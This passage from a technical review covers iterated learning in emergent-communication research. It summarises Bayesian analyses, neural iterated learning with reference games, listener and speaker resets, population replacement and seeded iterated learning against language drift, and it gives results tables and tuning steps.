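The outcome changes if learners always choose the code with the highest posterior probability. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, examined learners who lean towards this strategy. As Kirby and colleagues explain in their later review, codes that were already probable then become more common than the prior would suggest. The effect is stronger when each learner sees little data, so the bottleneck matters again.

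An example from Griffiths and Kalish shows how large the exaggeration can be. Two languages, A and B, agree on half of all objects. Each learner sees one example, speakers make an error 5% of the time, and the prior gives A a probability of 60%. If learners pick a language at random from the posterior, the chain spends 60% of its time in A.

Now suppose that pupils always choose the more probable language. Half the time, the example is about an object on which the languages agree, so it gives no information and the pupil chooses A. A pupil taught by a speaker of B switches to A 52.5% of the time, with 50% coming from these examples and 2.5% from speaker errors on the other objects. A pupil taught by a speaker of A switches to B only after an error on an object where the languages differ, which happens 2.5% of the time. In the long run, the share of generations that use A is 52.5 / (52.5 +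 2.5), or about 95%.

The prior probability of 60% doesn't appear in this calculation. Any value above 50% and below 95% would give the same result, so a very weak bias can have the same effect as a strong one. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths conclude from this that cultural transmission can shield the strength of an innate bias from natural selection.

The simulations with four meanings follow the same pattern. When the prior assigned half the probability to compositional codes and learners saw one example, only compositional codes appeared. With ten examples, other codes appeared for short periods. When the prior assigned 1% of the probability to compositional codes, learners never chose them.

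That last result is partly an artefact of how Griffiths and Kalish define "holistic", which covers all 256 possible mappings, including ambiguous ones and exact copies of the four compositional codes. With the 1% prior, each copy was more probable than the original, so learners always chose the copy.

Neural networks don't clearly belong to either category. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent can be interpreted as choosing the most probable hypothesis, which would put networks among the learners that exaggerate their biases. But the outcome also depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners. Ren and colleagues found that excessive training lowered the final topographic similarity, as the theory predicts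 for learners who choose the most probable code, but a chain that was converging more slowly would look much the same after 80 generations.

The question also matters to researchers who use such chains to infer a language model's prior, because the method assumes that the model samples from its posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) develops a way to tell whether a model is sampling or choosing deterministically.

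### The same process strengthens other biases

Neither Bayesian result is specific to compositional codes. If some other property were easier to learn, the chain should favour that property instead. Work on the meanings of words such as "many" and "few" supports this prediction.

If many Amsterdammers ride a heavy bike to work, then many ride a bike to work. "Few" reverses the inference: if few ride a bike to work, then few ride a heavy one. Linguists call words with either pattern monotone. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, discuss a proposal by Barwise and Cooper that all simple words like "many" and "few", in every language, are monotone or combine monotone meanings with "and", as "exactly three" combines "at least three" and "at most three". On this view, no language has a simple word for "an even number of".

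In 2021, Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik ran iterated learning on such meanings with neural networks as the learners, and monotone meanings evolved reliably. Networks might find monotone meanings easier to learn because of the spillover between examples. Adding one person to a group never turns "at least three" from true to false, but it always changes whether "an even number of" is true. Each example of "an even number of" therefore misleads the learner about the closest cases, much as each example of a holistic code does.

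To track such changes, the researchers score each meaning from 0 to 1 for how monotone it is. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report 0.001 for "an even number of" and 0.7517 for "some". The second figure must be a mistake, because "some" is fully monotone and scores 1 by their own definition. It probably belongs to "between 3 and 5", their other example.

### A proof about "active bases"

Ren, Galkin and colleagues also give a proof that relearning simplifies what a model has learned, adapting an earlier analysis of models trained repeatedly on their own predictions. In each generation, the model learns the function with the smallest complexity penalty that still fits its training labels to within a set error. A typical penalty is larger for functions that change steeply.

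The solution breaks the labels down into a set of basic patterns and multiplies the strength of pattern *j* by

dⱼ / (c + dⱼ)

Here dⱼ is large for patterns that the penalty favours, and c is a positive number that can differ between generations. The factor is always below 1. Since the next model learns from these weakened predictions, the factors multiply over the generations. If c is 1 throughout, a pattern with d = 9 keeps 90% of its strength each generation, and one with d = 1 keeps 50%. After five generations, the first has 59% of its original strength left and the second has 3%. Later models therefore have fewer "active bases", the patterns that still contribute noticeably to a model's output.

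Ren, Galkin and colleagues connect this to compositional codes using an example world of 16 objects, which vary in two attributes with four values each. Memorising the code takes 16 rules, while a compositional code needs nine, one for how the parts combine and four for each attribute. They argue that a model with few active bases has to reuse rules.

The proof applies to a linear model with an explicit complexity penalty, trained on a simple classification task with the same inputs in every generation. It involves no discrete messages and no game. The link to compositional codes is only an analogy, because the bases are mathematical patterns that depend on the penalty and the inputs, and nothing in the proof shows that the surviving ones correspond to rules such as "*b* means red". In the main text, Ren, Galkin and colleagues go further and say that deep networks share the human preference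 for simplicity. The proof supports the narrower claim that relearning strengthens whatever preference the penalty already imposes.

### Why the code must also be useful

Every factor in the proof is below 1, so all the patterns eventually fade and the model's output shrinks towards zero for every input. Ren, Galkin and colleagues acknowledge that too many generations of pure relearning would therefore harm generalisation.

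Fully degenerate codes have the shortest descriptions of all, and Ren and colleagues note that speakers also quickly learn partly ambiguous codes with high topographic similarity. An advantage for simple codes therefore can't produce a useful language by itself.

Kirby demonstrated this in another version of the earlier 100-object simulation, where agents could describe an object with a unique label, eight two-valued features or only two such features. They settled on the two features, which gave them four words and four possible messages for all 100 objects. When Kirby then placed each object among several others and had speakers reject any description that also fitted one of the others, the eight-feature scheme took over.

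In a chain of neural networks, the reference game supplies this expressivity pressure. Ren and colleagues tested how well it works by encouraging degenerate codes. In one test, every new speaker learned a fully degenerate code before it saw the previous generation's data. In another, degenerate pairs made up more than half of that data. Topographic similarity and accuracy on unseen objects still ended up much higher than in networks that were never reset.

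## Running the loop with two agents and a reference game

In 2020, Ren and colleagues combined early-stopped relearning with a reference game in a procedure they call neural iterated learning. It's simple enough to code in an afternoon, but some details are easy to get wrong.

### The two networks

The speaker receives each object as a list of zeros and ones. With eight colours and eight shapes, the list has 16 places, with a 1 marking the object's colour and another marking its shape. A small feed-forward network turns the list into a vector. An LSTM, a network that processes sequences one step at a time, then produces the message from this vector. At each step it assigns a probability to every symbol in the vocabulary, based in part on the symbols produced so far.

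The listener uses an LSTM to turn the message into a vector and a feed-forward network to turn each candidate object into a vector. Each candidate's score is the dot product of its vector and the message vector, and the listener is more likely to choose candidates with higher scores.

Choosing a symbol is an all-or-nothing step, so ordinary gradient descent can't trace the listener's mistakes back to the speaker. Ren and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes rewarded choices more probable. The two networks follow these gradients:

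speaker: E[R × ∇log p(m | x)] + λₛ × ∇H[p(m | x)]

listener: E[R × ∇log p(c | m, candidates)] + λₗ × ∇H[p(c | m, candidates)]

Here x is the target object, m is the message and c is the listener's choice. R is 1 if the choice is correct and 0 otherwise. H is the entropy of a network's choices, which is high when the network spreads probability over many options. The entropy term therefore rewards a network for continuing to try alternatives, and the weights λₛ and λₗ scale that reward.

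Ren and colleagues don't include these weights in their table of settings. Reasonable starting values are 0.1 for the speaker and 0.05 for the listener, which Li and Bowling (2019) used in a similar game in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*. The pseudocode updates the networks only after a correct choice, whereas the entropy term in the formula also applies after a wrong one.

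### One generation, step by step

The first data set pairs objects with random messages. Each generation then runs as follows:

1. Give both networks new random weights.
2. Train the speaker on object–message pairs from the previous generation's data. The loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct symbols a high probability. Stop before the speaker has copied the data perfectly.
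3. Let the speaker describe objects to the listener, and update only the listener, using REINFORCE.
4. Let the two play the reference game, and update both with REINFORCE.
5. Show objects to the speaker and save its messages as the next generation's data.

The new listener never sees the old data. It learns the old code second-hand, from a speaker that has only partly learned it.

| Setting | Values in Ren and colleagues' experiments |
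|---|---|
| Objects | 64 (2 attributes with 8 values each) |
| Message length | 2 symbols, or 3 in some runs |
| Vocabulary | 8 symbols, up to 72 in some runs |
| Candidates, including the target | 2, 5, 15 or 30 |
| Generations | 80 or 100 |
| Teaching the speaker (step 2) | 100 to 8,000 rounds |
| Teaching the listener (step 3) | 10 to 800 batches |
| Playing the game (step 4) | 100 to 8,000 rounds |
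| Labelling objects (step 5) | 10, 100 or 1,000 rounds |
| Hidden layer and batch size | 128 and 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.001 |

The table counts the speaker's lessons in rounds and the listener's in batches, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. About 1,000 to 2,000 rounds for the speaker and 100 to 200 batches for the listener worked best.

The speaker can label every object in step 5, so the bottleneck comes from ending its successor's training early. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* that most deep-learning versions of iterated learning also don't limit the number of examples. Any objects held out to measure accuracy must stay out of step 5 as well as the game, or the next speaker will train on them.

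### Near-perfect play can hide a bad code

Ren and colleagues compared four versions of the procedure, which reset both networks, only the speaker, only the listener, or neither. They ran the comparison ten times with different random seeds. All four versions reached near-perfect play by the end of each generation, so the game score can't be used to tell which one produced a structured code.

They print two codes that show how much the score can leave out. In one, from a run that reset both networks, the first letter marked colour and the second marked shape for 61 of the 64 objects. Of the three exceptions, the green triangle shared a message with the green circle, and the messages for the yellow star and the red capsule were swapped. The topographic similarity of this code was 0.93.

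The code from a run without resets had a topographic similarity of only 0.23. It has 44 different messages for the 64 objects, although Ren and colleagues describe both codes as almost unambiguous. Four brown objects (the circle, star, diamond and capsule) share the message *db*. These shared messages rarely cause errors in the game, because objects with the same message seldom appear among the same few candidates. With five candidates picked at random, a listener that knew this code would still choose correctly about 97% of the time.

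Held-out objects reveal the difference. Ren and colleagues kept 8, 16 or 32 of the 64 objects out of training and then tested the networks on them:

| Objects held out | Neither reset | Only listener reset | Only speaker reset | Both reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.136 | 0.094 | 0.598 | 0.847 |
| 16 | 0.132 | 0.152 | 0.280 | 0.755 |
| 32 | 0.102 | 0.116 | 0.210 | 0.558 |

Accuracy on the training objects was at least 0.943 in every case. With 32 objects held out, the networks that were never reset had the highest training accuracy of the four versions (0.995) and the lowest held-out accuracy.

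Resetting the speaker matters most, which makes sense because the speaker's weights determine the code. But resetting the speaker alone is much less effective when 16 objects are missing. The old listener was trained on the old messages, so the new speaker probably earns more reward by returning to them.

Resetting only the listener made no clear difference to held-out accuracy. This version scored below the one without resets in one row and above it in the other two, with gaps of 0.01 to 0.04. Ren and colleagues give no error bars for this comparison, but in another experiment that used eight symbols and the same message length, the full procedure's held-out accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.14, so gaps this small mean little.

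The table also doesn't show how far the weakest versions are from chance, because Ren and colleagues don't state how many candidates the listener chose from. A score of 0.136 would be below chance with five candidates and about twice chance with 15.

### What the correlation of 0.928 can show

The correlation of 0.928 between topographic similarity and held-out accuracy comes from a separate set of runs. Ren and colleagues chose the training lengths at random, from 60 to 4,000 for the speaker and from 5 to 200 for the listener, and tested each run on eight held-out objects. The p-value is 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰⁴, so a correlation this strong would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

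However, these runs differed in how long the networks trained, and a bad training length lowers both topographic similarity and accuracy on new objects. For example, a speaker that gets too few lessons inherits almost nothing from the previous generation, so its code is poorly structured and its listener fails on new objects. The correlation shows that topographic similarity is a good guide to which training lengths will produce networks that generalise, which is useful for tuning the procedure. It doesn't show that structure caused the accuracy, or that the more structured of two runs with the same settings would generalise better.

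Chaabouni and colleagues compared runs within each of their settings and found almost no relationship between topographic similarity and generalisation. In the 2022 study *Emergent Communication*, Rita and colleagues varied how long the listener trained between the speaker's updates, and found that the two measures rose and fell together. Runs with an ordinary listener, which trained continuously alongside the speaker, all fell within a narrow range. Rita and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Chaabouni and colleagues found no correlation.

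### Resetting only the listener

Li and Bowling kept one speaker throughout and trained it with 50 new listeners in a row, each for 6,000 iterations. They reasoned that a speaker that repeatedly teaches beginners will drift towards a code that beginners learn easily. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) pointed out that this isn't quite iterated learning, in which a listener later becomes a speaker. Here no network learns to speak from another network's messages.

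The game had 32 objects (eight colours and four shapes), two-letter messages from an alphabet of eight, and five candidates. Li and Bowling ran each version 1,000 times. They measured how easy a code was to teach by how fast new listeners' success rate rose. For this test, they froze the speaker, took its most probable message for each object, and trained 30 new listeners for 1,000 iterations each.

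The agents succeeded in about 97% of games with or without resets. With resets, the codes became easier to teach as training went on, and average topographic similarity rose to 0.59. Without resets, the codes became harder to teach, and similarity fell to 0.51. With so many runs, this difference isn't due to chance, but the average code was still far from fully compositional.

Li and Bowling suspect that resetting the listener improves the speaker by disrupting it. A new listener guesses correctly only 20% of the time, so the speaker suddenly earns much less reward. The entropy term then has more influence, and the speaker tries other messages, some of which are easier to learn.

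Two further results support this explanation. When the speaker talked to ten listeners that were replaced one at a time, success dropped only to about 82% after each replacement, and topographic similarity stayed near 0.56. Topographic similarity rose to 0.59 when all ten were replaced at once. Li and Bowling also found that an entropy weight of 0.05 for the speaker, instead of 0.1, was too small to reveal the effect of the resets, so that weight is worth checking first if the method shows no effect.

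In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, however, Li and Bowling reported that codes changed by a similar amount with and without resets, with as much as half the code changing in 6,000 iterations. If that holds up, resets must work by affecting which changes survive, not by making the speaker change its code more.

### Why the listener-only results disagree

Li and Bowling's results conflict less with those of Ren and colleagues than they appear to. In both experiments, resetting only the listener produced higher topographic similarity than using no resets. Ren and colleagues then tested held-out objects and found no clear benefit, whereas Li and Bowling trained on all 32 objects and did not run such a test. A modest gain in topographic similarity may be too small to help with new combinations.

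Ren and colleagues also taught each new listener the code before play began, which prevented the sudden loss of reward that Li and Bowling consider essential. Without this training, topographic similarity fell at the start of play. The two findings are compatible if disruption damages a code that is already well structured but gives a speaker with a mediocre code a chance to find a better one over thousands of iterations.

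Rita and colleagues showed that listener resets can greatly improve generalisation. They used objects with six attributes of ten values each and trained the agents on 4,000 of the million combinations. After every update to the speaker, they reset the listener and trained it only until its accuracy on a separate set of objects stopped improving. Accuracy on the attributes of new objects rose from 0.58 to 0.95, and topographic similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.39.

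They attribute this to overfitting by ordinary listeners. Once a listener has memorised what each training message means, training no longer pushes the speaker to make its messages regular. When Rita and colleagues trained the new listeners for too long between updates, most of the benefit disappeared. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues and by Li and Bowling, listeners played with the same speaker for thousands of rounds, so they had plenty of time to overfit.

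Rita and colleagues also measured generalisation with a new listener whose training they stopped early, while Ren and colleagues tested the listener that had played the game. Some of the low scores in the reset comparison may therefore be due to the listener. A researcher can check this by freezing the speaker, training a new listener on the training objects, and testing it on the held-out ones.

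Resetting only the listener still gives mixed results. In Kaszyński's experiments with physics videos, it raised the share of runs with compositional codes from 20% to 54%. But Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, got much higher topographic similarity in Li and Bowling's game by resetting 90% of the weights in both networks. They argue that resets work because networks forget the irregular parts of a code first, and that resetting only the listener does this poorly because the speaker controls the messages.

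Zhou and colleagues say their method puts no pressure on the speaker to develop a code that is easy to teach. This is an overstatement, since a listener that loses 90% of its weights must also relearn most of the code. Their experiment better supports the claim that the speaker needs to forget too, which is consistent with the reset comparison.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated Ren and colleagues' procedure and tracked topographic similarity through each phase. Ren and colleagues expected it to rise while the speaker learned the old code and stay level during play, but Zhou and colleagues found that it generally overtook the previous generation's level only during play. They think the short learning phase preserves the regular parts of the code and the game then builds on those parts. Recording topographic similarity after each phase is therefore useful, because a speaker whose code is less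 structured than its predecessor's after the learning phase may still overtake it during play.

### Replacing members of a population

Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, left out the lessons. In their game, one network sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values. The two networks then exchange messages for two rounds, each sending one symbol per round, and the second network has to report two of the attributes, such as colour and shape. The pair earns a reward only if both are correct.

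Five networks of each kind formed a population, and training paired them at random. Every 25,000 epochs, the researchers reset one network of each kind, so most of the population always used the existing code. A newcomer learned the code only by playing with partners that already used it, since matching their usage was the quickest way to earn rewards. The runs lasted 199,000 epochs, enough for seven replacements of each kind.

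For the test, Cogswell and colleagues held out every object with certain pairs of values, such as all green dotted objects. This is stricter than holding out single objects, because a network can't succeed by memorising a symbol for each pair of values. Accuracy on the held-out objects rose from 13% to 46% in the best configuration. For each type of network they tried, populations with replacement did better than populations trained for just as long without it. It made little difference whether they replaced the oldest networks, the least accurate ones or random ones.

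Because nobody taught the newcomers directly, Cogswell and colleagues checked whether the code passed between networks. They compared the symbols that different members used for the same object in the same situation. Members of the same population used similar symbols, while networks trained separately did not. Replacing members with newcomers made the codes within a population more alike.

These results show that newcomers can pick up a code without explicit lessons, but they don't show that a highly regular code is possible without them. The 46% can't be compared with Ren and colleagues' 84.7% because it comes from a dialogue game and a stricter test. Even without replacement, populations usually did better than single pairs, so part of the total gain came from having several partners.

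### What later work kept

Later researchers mostly kept the alternation between learning from a predecessor and performing a task, but changed what the learner copies. *CtD* (2026) lists resetting the agents' weights between iterations among the first ways to apply iterated learning to communication games. Elberg and colleagues still train a new speaker in each generation, but instead of reproducing the old messages, it only has to make the old listener reconstruct the same image, so it can find a different code.

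*Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA* (Vani, Schwarzer and Lu, 2021) replaced the messages with programs for answering questions about images. In 2023, Ren, Galkin and colleagues applied the procedure to image recognition and replaced the LSTM's messages with simplicial embeddings, which are vectors split into groups, where the numbers in each group add up to one. Ordinary gradients can pass through these vectors but not through sampled symbols, so the task no longer needs REINFORCE.

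## Setting the bottleneck: how much to transmit, how long to train, what to reset

A chain's success depends partly on how much of the old code reaches each new learner. Researchers control this amount in several ways and call most of them a bottleneck, so a "tighter bottleneck" may refer to different changes in different papers.

### What researchers mean by a bottleneck

In the original simulations, the bottleneck was the number of examples. Kirby varied this number in the simulated world of 100 objects. With 100 examples per generation, a holistic code had disappeared by generation 50. With 400 examples, agents could still name 61% of the objects at that point, and 31% after 300 generations. Kirby picked the objects at random, with repeats, so 400 examples cover about 98 of the 100 objects on average. Losing 2% per generation still adds up. (The labels that lasted were probably ambiguous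 ones. If each object got one of 256 labels at random, as in Kirby's other runs, about a third of the objects shared a label with another object, and a shared label survives if any of its objects comes up.)

Ren and colleagues, by contrast, withhold almost none of the objects from the speaker and rely on ending its teaching early. If each round of teaching uses one pair, as their pseudocode indicates, even 400 rounds cover 99.8% of the 64 objects on average.

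In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) give a reason for limiting the number of training steps instead of the number of examples. Neural networks are far worse than Kirby's idealised learners at generalising from a few examples. Short training makes it harder for the networks to memorise the data, but doesn't reduce the number of examples available to them.

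Resetting a network's weights erases what it has already learned, so the code it ends up with depends more on the training that follows. The reset doesn't limit that training. Without a reset, the network would retain the irregular parts of the code, and limited training would do little to remove them.

Message capacity, the number of different messages that the length and vocabulary allow, limits the code and not the teaching. It applies even to networks that never form a chain. Ren and colleagues varied it for their 64 objects:

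| Vocabulary | Topographic similarity (2 symbols) | Held-out accuracy (2 symbols) | Topographic similarity (3 symbols) | Held-out accuracy (3 symbols) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.986 | 0.868 | 0.712 | 0.804 |
| 12 | 0.937 | 0.914 | 0.833 | 0.677 |
| 16 | 0.933 | 0.833 | 0.798 | 0.773 |
| 24 | 0.854 | 0.866 | 0.777 | 0.858 |
| 40 | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.793 | 0.867 |
| 72 | 0.793 | 0.828 | 0.780 | 0.900 |

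Two symbols from a vocabulary of eight give exactly 64 messages, and this tight fit produced the highest topographic similarity. But topographic similarity was still 0.793 with 5,184 possible two-symbol messages, compared with about 0.3 for networks that kept their weights throughout, so most of the structure comes from relearning. Held-out accuracy showed no clear trend with vocabulary size for two-symbol messages, and was highest with the largest vocabulary for three-symbol messages. Limiting the number of messages therefore improves topographic similarity more than generalisation.

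### How long to teach the speaker

The best evidence on training length comes from Ren and colleagues, who ran the whole chain with ten different amounts of teaching for the speaker:

| Teaching rounds | Reward, generations 71–80 | Topographic similarity, generations 1–10 | Topographic similarity, generations 71–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.293 | 0.225 | 0.203 |
| 200 | 0.828 | 0.429 | 0.706 |
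| 400 | 0.928 | 0.452 | 0.836 |
| 800 | 0.951 | 0.483 | 0.886 |
| 1,200 | 0.958 | 0.556 | 0.899 |
| 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.575 | 0.935 |
| 2,000 | 0.952 | 0.566 | 0.936 |
| 3,000 | 0.956 | 0.494 | 0.929 |
| 5,000 | 0.955 | 0.481 | 0.889 |
| 8,000 | 0.949 | 0.443 | 0.837 |

With 100 rounds, a new speaker gets fewer than two lessons per object and inherits almost nothing. Topographic similarity is no higher at the end of the chain than at the start. Reward is also low, probably because one generation of play is too short to build a working code from scratch.

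With 8,000 rounds, the speaker trains on each object about 125 times and copies the old code's quirks. The reward looks normal. Topographic similarity still rises over the chain, but it starts lower than in the best runs and ends about 0.1 below them.

The reward doesn't help find the best number of rounds, since it stays near 0.95 from 800 rounds on. Topographic similarity isn't enough either, because the chains with 400 and 8,000 rounds have almost the same scores at both ends, although the first needs more teaching and the second needs less. Counting how many of the taught messages the new speaker reproduces exactly, after the lessons and before the game, can tell them apart. The lessons are too short if it reproduces very few, and too long if it reproduces nearly all of them while the code is still irregular.

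The same two chains show that the method tolerates moderate errors. Missing the best value by a factor of four or five in either direction loses only about 0.1, but using a twentieth of the best value ruins the chain. It is therefore safer to start with lessons that are too long and then shorten them.

In Ren and colleagues' experiment, a single learner that stopped at the right moment could not replace the whole chain, because even the best setting averaged only 0.575 over the first ten generations. Jarvis, Klein and Rosman reached the same conclusion in a 2026 analysis of deep linear networks, which are simple enough to study with equations. In these networks, compositional structure took several generations to emerge, and the chain could generalise better than a single network with the best possible stopping time. But the networks learned to ignore irrelevant features of the input only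 when the data set was extremely large.

In an earlier analysis, *A Linear Network Theory of Iterated Learning*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) found that the procedure works only in networks with more than one layer of weights. Even a quick test of the method therefore needs a learner with at least two.

### How many pairs to teach

Withholding pairs is a more natural choice when there are too many meanings for a speaker to label them all. The most detailed evidence comes from the autoencoder models mentioned earlier, in which meanings and messages are strings of *n* bits.

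In an older version, each agent had one network, which turned messages into meanings. To speak, the agent had to invert this network by calculating how well every possible message fitted every possible meaning. That takes 65,536 calculations for 8 bits, 4.3 billion for 16 bits and about a trillion for 20 bits. Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton (2024), in *An iterated learning model of language change*, avoid this step by giving each agent a second network. An encoder turns meanings into messages, and a decoder turns messages into meanings. A new pupil learns as follows:

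1. The tutor picks a random sample of meanings and labels them with its own messages.
2. The pupil trains its encoder on one of these pairs and its decoder on another.
3. The pupil joins the two networks and feeds in 20 meanings without messages, one at a time. Each time, it adjusts both networks so that the meaning that comes out is closer to the one that went in.
4. The pupil repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used every pair, and goes through the whole sample 20 times. It can then teach the next pupil immediately.

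In step 3 the message bits can take any value between 0 and 1, so the method doesn't need reinforcement learning.

De Ponte and colleagues' setup is a good baseline for a new implementation. They used 16-bit strings, which give 65,536 possible meanings, and taught each pupil only 320 meaning-signal pairs, covering about 0.5% of the meanings. They used another 480 meanings for the reconstruction in step 3. For every encoder update, they updated the decoder once and the joined networks 20 times, all with a learning rate of 0.5. Averaged over 30 runs, expressivity, compositionality and stability all came close to their maximum of 1 within about 20 generations. All meanings were equally likely in this baseline, and unequal frequencies can change the result considerably.

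Once such a code has formed, it seems robust. In *Modeling language contact with the Iterated Learning Model*, Bullock and Houghton (2024) used this type of agent to study contact between languages and found that the languages keep their core traits after mixing.

#### Without reconstruction, the code collapses

When Bunyan and colleagues trained only an encoder, the chain soon used the same message for every meaning. The encoder tended to give an unseen meaning a message it had already seen in training, so each generation used fewer messages than the last. Adding a separately trained decoder doesn't help, because the decoder doesn't affect the messages the next learner sees.

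Reconstruction prevents the collapse because a decoder can't recover two different meanings from the same message. It provides the pressure for expressivity that the reference game provides in Ren and colleagues' procedure. Bunyan and colleagues also tried penalising the encoder directly for giving similar messages to different meanings. This failed, probably because the penalty covered only the taught meanings, while the collapse began with the untaught ones. Reconstructing messages from messages, instead of meanings from meanings, also failed. Early tutors use only a few messages, and training on those made the code even less expressive.

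The choice of meanings for reconstruction matters more in large worlds. With 8 bits, pupils could reuse the meanings from their lessons. With 16 bits and 160 taught pairs, reusing those 160 meanings left the code only partly structured, even after 250 generations. Using a separate random sample of 480 meanings solved the problem. These extra meanings are easy to supply because nobody has to label them.

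#### Too few pairs are worse than too many

If each pupil sees too few pairs, the code never stabilizes, because each one fills the gaps differently and passes a different code to the next.

Bunyan and colleagues looked for the best number of pairs at each string length. They counted how many generations the chain took to push all three measures above 0.95, averaged this over 25 runs, and chose the number of pairs that needed the fewest. The results fit a straight line:

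best number of pairs ≈ 10.5*n* − 11.6

This gives 72 pairs for 8 bits, or 28% of all meanings, and 156 pairs for 16 bits, or 0.24%. The number of meanings doubles with each extra bit, but the pupil needs only about ten more examples, because it has to learn which message bit goes with which meaning bit. Bunyan and colleagues caution that the estimates are noisy and that their definition of "best" is somewhat arbitrary, but the line is still a much better starting point than a fixed percentage of the code.

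De Ponte and colleagues taught about twice as many pairs as the formula suggests, with no apparent harm. Teaching too many pairs clearly reduced expressivity and compositionality in the older model, as the usual account of the bottleneck predicts, but it hardly affected the autoencoder model. With 8 bits, the autoencoder model developed an expressive, compositional and stable code even when the tutor taught all 256 pairs.

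Bunyan and colleagues suggest that reconstruction itself creates a bottleneck. The first codes in a chain are ambiguous, so a pupil can't both copy its tutor faithfully and recover every meaning. It has to depart from the tutor's code even when it sees all of it. Stability was low in the first few generations of these runs, which fits this explanation. The small size of the networks may also contribute. An 8-bit encoder has only 144 adjustable weights, so it may be unable to memorise an irregular code however many pairs it sees. A larger network might still need a limit on the data.

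Networks can also be too small to keep a code stable. With 20 bits, 200 taught pairs and 20 hidden units, the codes became expressive and compositional, but stability stayed just above 0.6. This instability is minor, because swapping the roles of two message bits is enough to lower stability to 0.5. Increasing the hidden layer to 30 units removed the problem.

### Which weights a new learner should start from

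Ren and colleagues give every new network random weights, which makes sense when the old code isn't worth preserving. Lu and colleagues instead start with networks that have learned English from human text, and want them to get better at a task without losing their English.

Such networks usually suffer from language drift. Once they are rewarded only for success at the task, they gradually turn the language into a private code. They may drop grammar that the task doesn't need, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?", or give a word a new meaning.

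Seeded iterated learning, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current student to create a teacher.
2. Train the teacher and its partner on the task for a short time.
3. Let the teacher label training inputs, and train the student to imitate these labels for a limited number of steps.
4. Hold the student fixed while its own partner adapts to it. The student then becomes the starting point for the next teacher.

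The student is therefore never reset. Lu and colleagues also tried resetting each student to its original weights, from before any task training, but the task score soon stopped improving. Starting from the latest student's weights preserves both the language and the progress on the task.

They tested the method in a translation game in which one network translates French into English and another translates that English into German. During the game, the networks are rewarded only for the German. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The rival method keeps training on human translations alongside the task, with a weight that sets how much they count.

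| Method | German (the task) | English (the language to preserve) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| Task training only | 27.1 | 14.5 |
| Task plus human text, weight 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 |
| Task plus human text, weight 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| Task plus human text, weight 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 |

Seeded iterated learning clearly beats training on the task alone. It scores less than one point higher in German than the rival method with a weight of 1, and the rival method produces slightly better English. When 22 people compared English captions from the different systems, the differences between these two methods were not statistically significant.

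The English can also be poor even when its score is unchanged. For a picture of a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the student wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". The original network was already a poor starting point, since it had written "a man named after a rock man".

The protection lasts only while the loop runs. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary task training, the English score immediately began to fall sharply, while the German score kept improving.

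*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) found that the methods differed more over longer runs. After about 150,000 steps, the rival method's English suddenly collapsed, and giving human text more weight only delayed this. But networks trained with seeded iterated learning assigned lower probabilities to real human translations. Adding human text to the teacher's training reduced this problem and avoided the collapse. Adding it to the student's lessons made training unstable, perhaps because the student then had to imitate two different styles of English.

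These translation results concern the preservation of a language, so they are only indirect evidence about compositional structure. A smaller experiment by Lu and colleagues tests it more directly. Objects had five properties with five values each, and the correct language had one word for each value. The networks first learned this language from only ten labelled objects, after which they got about 65% of the words right on new objects. Seeded iterated learning then extended this partly learned compositional language to more objects, raising the score well above what the other methods achieved, although the networks received no further correct labels.

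This experiment also shows how the settings interact. For any given length of imitation, a medium amount of task training for the teacher worked best, because imitation kept interrupting the student's progress when there was too little, and the teacher drifted before it produced any labels when there was too much.

Very long imitation, surprisingly, did no harm as long as the student saw only the teacher's most probable message for each object. When the student instead learned the teacher's full probabilities for all messages, long imitation lowered the language score. The most probable message leaves out the teacher's hesitations and minor habits, so it acts as a bottleneck even when training is long. (Sampling temperature, which controls how often a network picks less probable outputs, also affects what gets through.)

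### Tuning a new system

No study has tuned all these settings together. The steps below change one setting at a time, starting with those that can make the others impossible to judge.

1. *Task training.* Train one set of networks without resets and note how long it takes to master the task. In the chain, play is too short if the reward is still climbing when a generation ends. If the aim is to preserve a language, play is too long when the language score drops noticeably between the beginning and end of the teacher's training.
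2. *Message capacity.* Allow at least as many messages as there are meanings. Capacity is too small if training accuracy stops below 100% while the speaker already uses every available message. A large surplus lowers topographic similarity, but it needs correcting only if held-out accuracy falls too.
3. *Starting weights.* Use random weights for a new code and the latest student's weights for an existing language. If topographic similarity stays level with a control that has no resets, the networks are probably keeping too much of their old training. If the task score stalls from one generation to the next, they are probably losing too much.
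4. *Length of the speaker's lessons.* Teach all the pairs at first, and try lengths that differ by a factor of two. Use the share of taught messages that the speaker reproduces to decide whether to lengthen or shorten the lessons.
5. *Preparation of the listener.* Train the listener on the new speaker's messages before play. If topographic similarity drops as soon as play begins, this phase is too short. The reward won't reveal the problem, since it stayed between 0.944 and 0.962 when Ren and colleagues varied this phase from 10 to 800 batches.
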